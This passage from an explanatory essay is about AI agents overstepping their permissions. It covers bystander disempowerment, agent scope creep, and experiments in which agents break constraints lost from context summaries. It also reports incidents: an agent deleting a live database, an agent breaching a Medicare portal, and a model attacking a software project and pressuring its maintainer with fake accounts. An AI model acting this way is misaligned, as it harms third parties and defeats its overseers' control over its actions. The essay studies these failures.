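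Most assistants serve a particular customer, and Bea isn't the customer of the AI next door. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to bystanders like her. In its office example, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps booking the scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for everyone else to arrange anything. The assistant may do this without having any goal that concerns the others.

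They built grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The user and the bystander each earned a point for reaching a goal square, after which a new goal appeared elsewhere. The assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment, here measured as the information that the user's actual actions carry about the later state of the world. The researchers measured the bystander's empowerment too, but the assistant got no reward for it. They defined disempowerment as

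$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A),$$

where $J_B$ is the bystander's empowerment added up over an episode, $\pi_A$ is what the assistant learned to do, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

The bystander lost empowerment in between 27% and 96% of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the conditions. Even with the same layout, the rate varied widely with the assistant's objective. More capable assistants didn't always do more damage. This is encouraging because it suggests that a strong assistant with a better objective could help its user without disempowering others.

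The experiment shows that an assistant can take power from a bystander without being told to. These figures don't measure how often real assistants disempower anyone. The bystanders were simple programs that never adapted to the assistant, and the formal definition counts any loss, however small. The figures also depend on the reference assistant, which is another baseline that somebody has to choose.

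AUP could miss this kind of loss because it measures the AI's abilities, not Bea's. A penalty based only on which states of the world remain reachable could miss it too. If the AI waters Bea's field whenever it chooses, the field can still get wet, but her actions no longer affect whether it does.

### Permission instead of ability

Existing AI products mostly limit agents through permissions. A permission is a boundary that somebody with authority sets, and it doesn't change when the agent's abilities do. If the AI guesses Bea's password, it gains the ability to run her pump but not permission to do so. The same separation between control and ownership protected the delivery driver's employer.

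*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products using public documentation up to April 2026. Sixteen let people configure the agent's scope, such as which folders, tools or websites it may use. Fifteen ask for approval while the agent works, and 14 let people write rules for it.

Some products enforce these limits by running the agent inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer that blocks most forbidden actions. Others put the rules in a text file and rely on the language model to follow them. Wang and colleagues compare this to asking the agent to promise to behave, because a malicious instruction that misleads the model can also make it ignore the file.

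The scope can also change during a session. Some products fix it at the start, such as Manus, an agent that works inside its own virtual machine. In most, the user can widen it but not easily narrow it again. A single request to reorganise code can produce dozens of approval prompts, and a tired user clicks "always allow". Wang and colleagues call the result "scope creep". They count only two products that support narrowing: the code editor Cursor, through its administrator settings, and the agent OpenClaw. Their appendix notes, however, that users of some others can edit the settings by hand. No product they surveyed showed users how far the scope had widened during a session.

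Scope creep resembles the AI that overrides Bea's pump on frosty nights, then whenever the river is low. With scope creep, however, the user agrees to every step, though clicking to dismiss a prompt is weak evidence of agreement to everything the agent does afterwards. In the survey's worst example, from July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues trace this to a scope that was too broad from the start, since it let the agent change live systems during a development task.

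The obvious remedy is to make permissions expire. If each night's permission to override Bea's pump ended in the morning, the AI would have to ask again, and she would notice how often it asked. But expiry would bring back some of the prompts people were trying to avoid. Sandboxes interrupt people less. Anthropic says that letting its coding agent act freely inside one reduced prompts by 84%, a figure cited in the survey.

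Developers also write limits on growth into their models' rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, as of late 2025, instructed models not to accumulate computing power, data or credentials as ends in themselves. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to gain or keep power in unauthorised ways. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

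Whether a rule protects Bea depends on its wording. A rule against acquiring things for their own sake wouldn't by itself cover an AI that takes her pump to finish the day's watering, because the AI wants the pump as a means. A rule requiring authorisation would cover it, as long as the farmer can't authorise the use of a pump that isn't his.

### When the limit drops out of the agent's memory

A limit that exists only as an instruction works only while the agent has that instruction. Agents on long tasks often run out of room for their full history and continue from a summary. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the summary keeps the goal but leaves out the prohibitions.

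The researchers gave five AI models ordinary office and technical jobs in a simulated environment and varied whether the task was urgent, whether the agent could still see its constraints, and whether a forbidden action was available. The agent always had a permitted way to proceed, and nobody tried to trick it. They counted a violation only if the agent actually changed something it had no authority to change. The main experiment had 1,200 runs across six kinds of work, and the violation rates were as follows.

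| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints still visible | 0% | 9.33% |
| Constraints missing from the summary | 0% | 55% |

The zeros in the left column are true by design, since an agent can't take an action that isn't available. Urgency mattered less than one might expect. When the constraints were missing and the forbidden action was available, urgency raised the rate from 49.3% to 60.7%, and one of the five models did slightly better under pressure.

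Ying and colleagues then tried ten new kinds of work, all urgent, with the constraints missing and the forbidden action available. Agents overstepped in 62% of 250 runs, ranging from 30% for one model to 92% for another. When the researchers repeated the tasks with the constraints restored, agents committed no violations in 250 runs. On four tasks chosen for their high violation rates, agents given a summary that kept the constraints also committed no violations, while agents given a summary that omitted them violated them in 87% of runs.

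In one case, the operator told an agent to prepare a plan for restoring an earlier version of some software but not to carry it out, and to wait for the person in charge if a check failed. The check failed. The agent restored the old version itself when it had a summary that omitted the prohibition, but the same model asked for permission when the summary included it.

Calling all of this disobedience would be a little harsh, since the agents had lost the rule they were breaking. A new employee with the same summary might also have gone ahead. But some models stopped to ask before a drastic step even without the rule, and we would want the same from an AI that can run a neighbour's pump but can't remember whether it's allowed to. In the main experiment, agents also broke the constraints in 28 of 300 runs where the constraints were fully visible. Keeping the rule visible helps a great deal,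 but it doesn't make it safe to leave a forbidden action available to the agent.

### Agents that overstepped outside a simulation

Two incidents in 2026 affected real systems. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

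In July, during a UK AI Security Institute test with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute describes the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and says no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. This didn't lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

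Both cases show that a capable agent can reach past the limits of its task into other people's systems, but not that an AI counts what it takes as part of itself. The replayed test is, if anything, evidence against this, because the model could often recognise that the harm would fall on somebody else and attacked anyway. Ying and colleagues' results can't settle the question either, because the researchers deliberately recorded what agents did, not how the agents conceived of it.

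Researchers could test for this difference by forbidding an agent to switch off a neighbour's simulated pump, letting it gain control of the pump in only some runs, and keeping the prohibition visible throughout. If the agent respected the rule while the pump was merely within reach but stopped applying it once it could reliably control the pump, that would be some evidence that its sense of its own boundary had expanded to include the pump.
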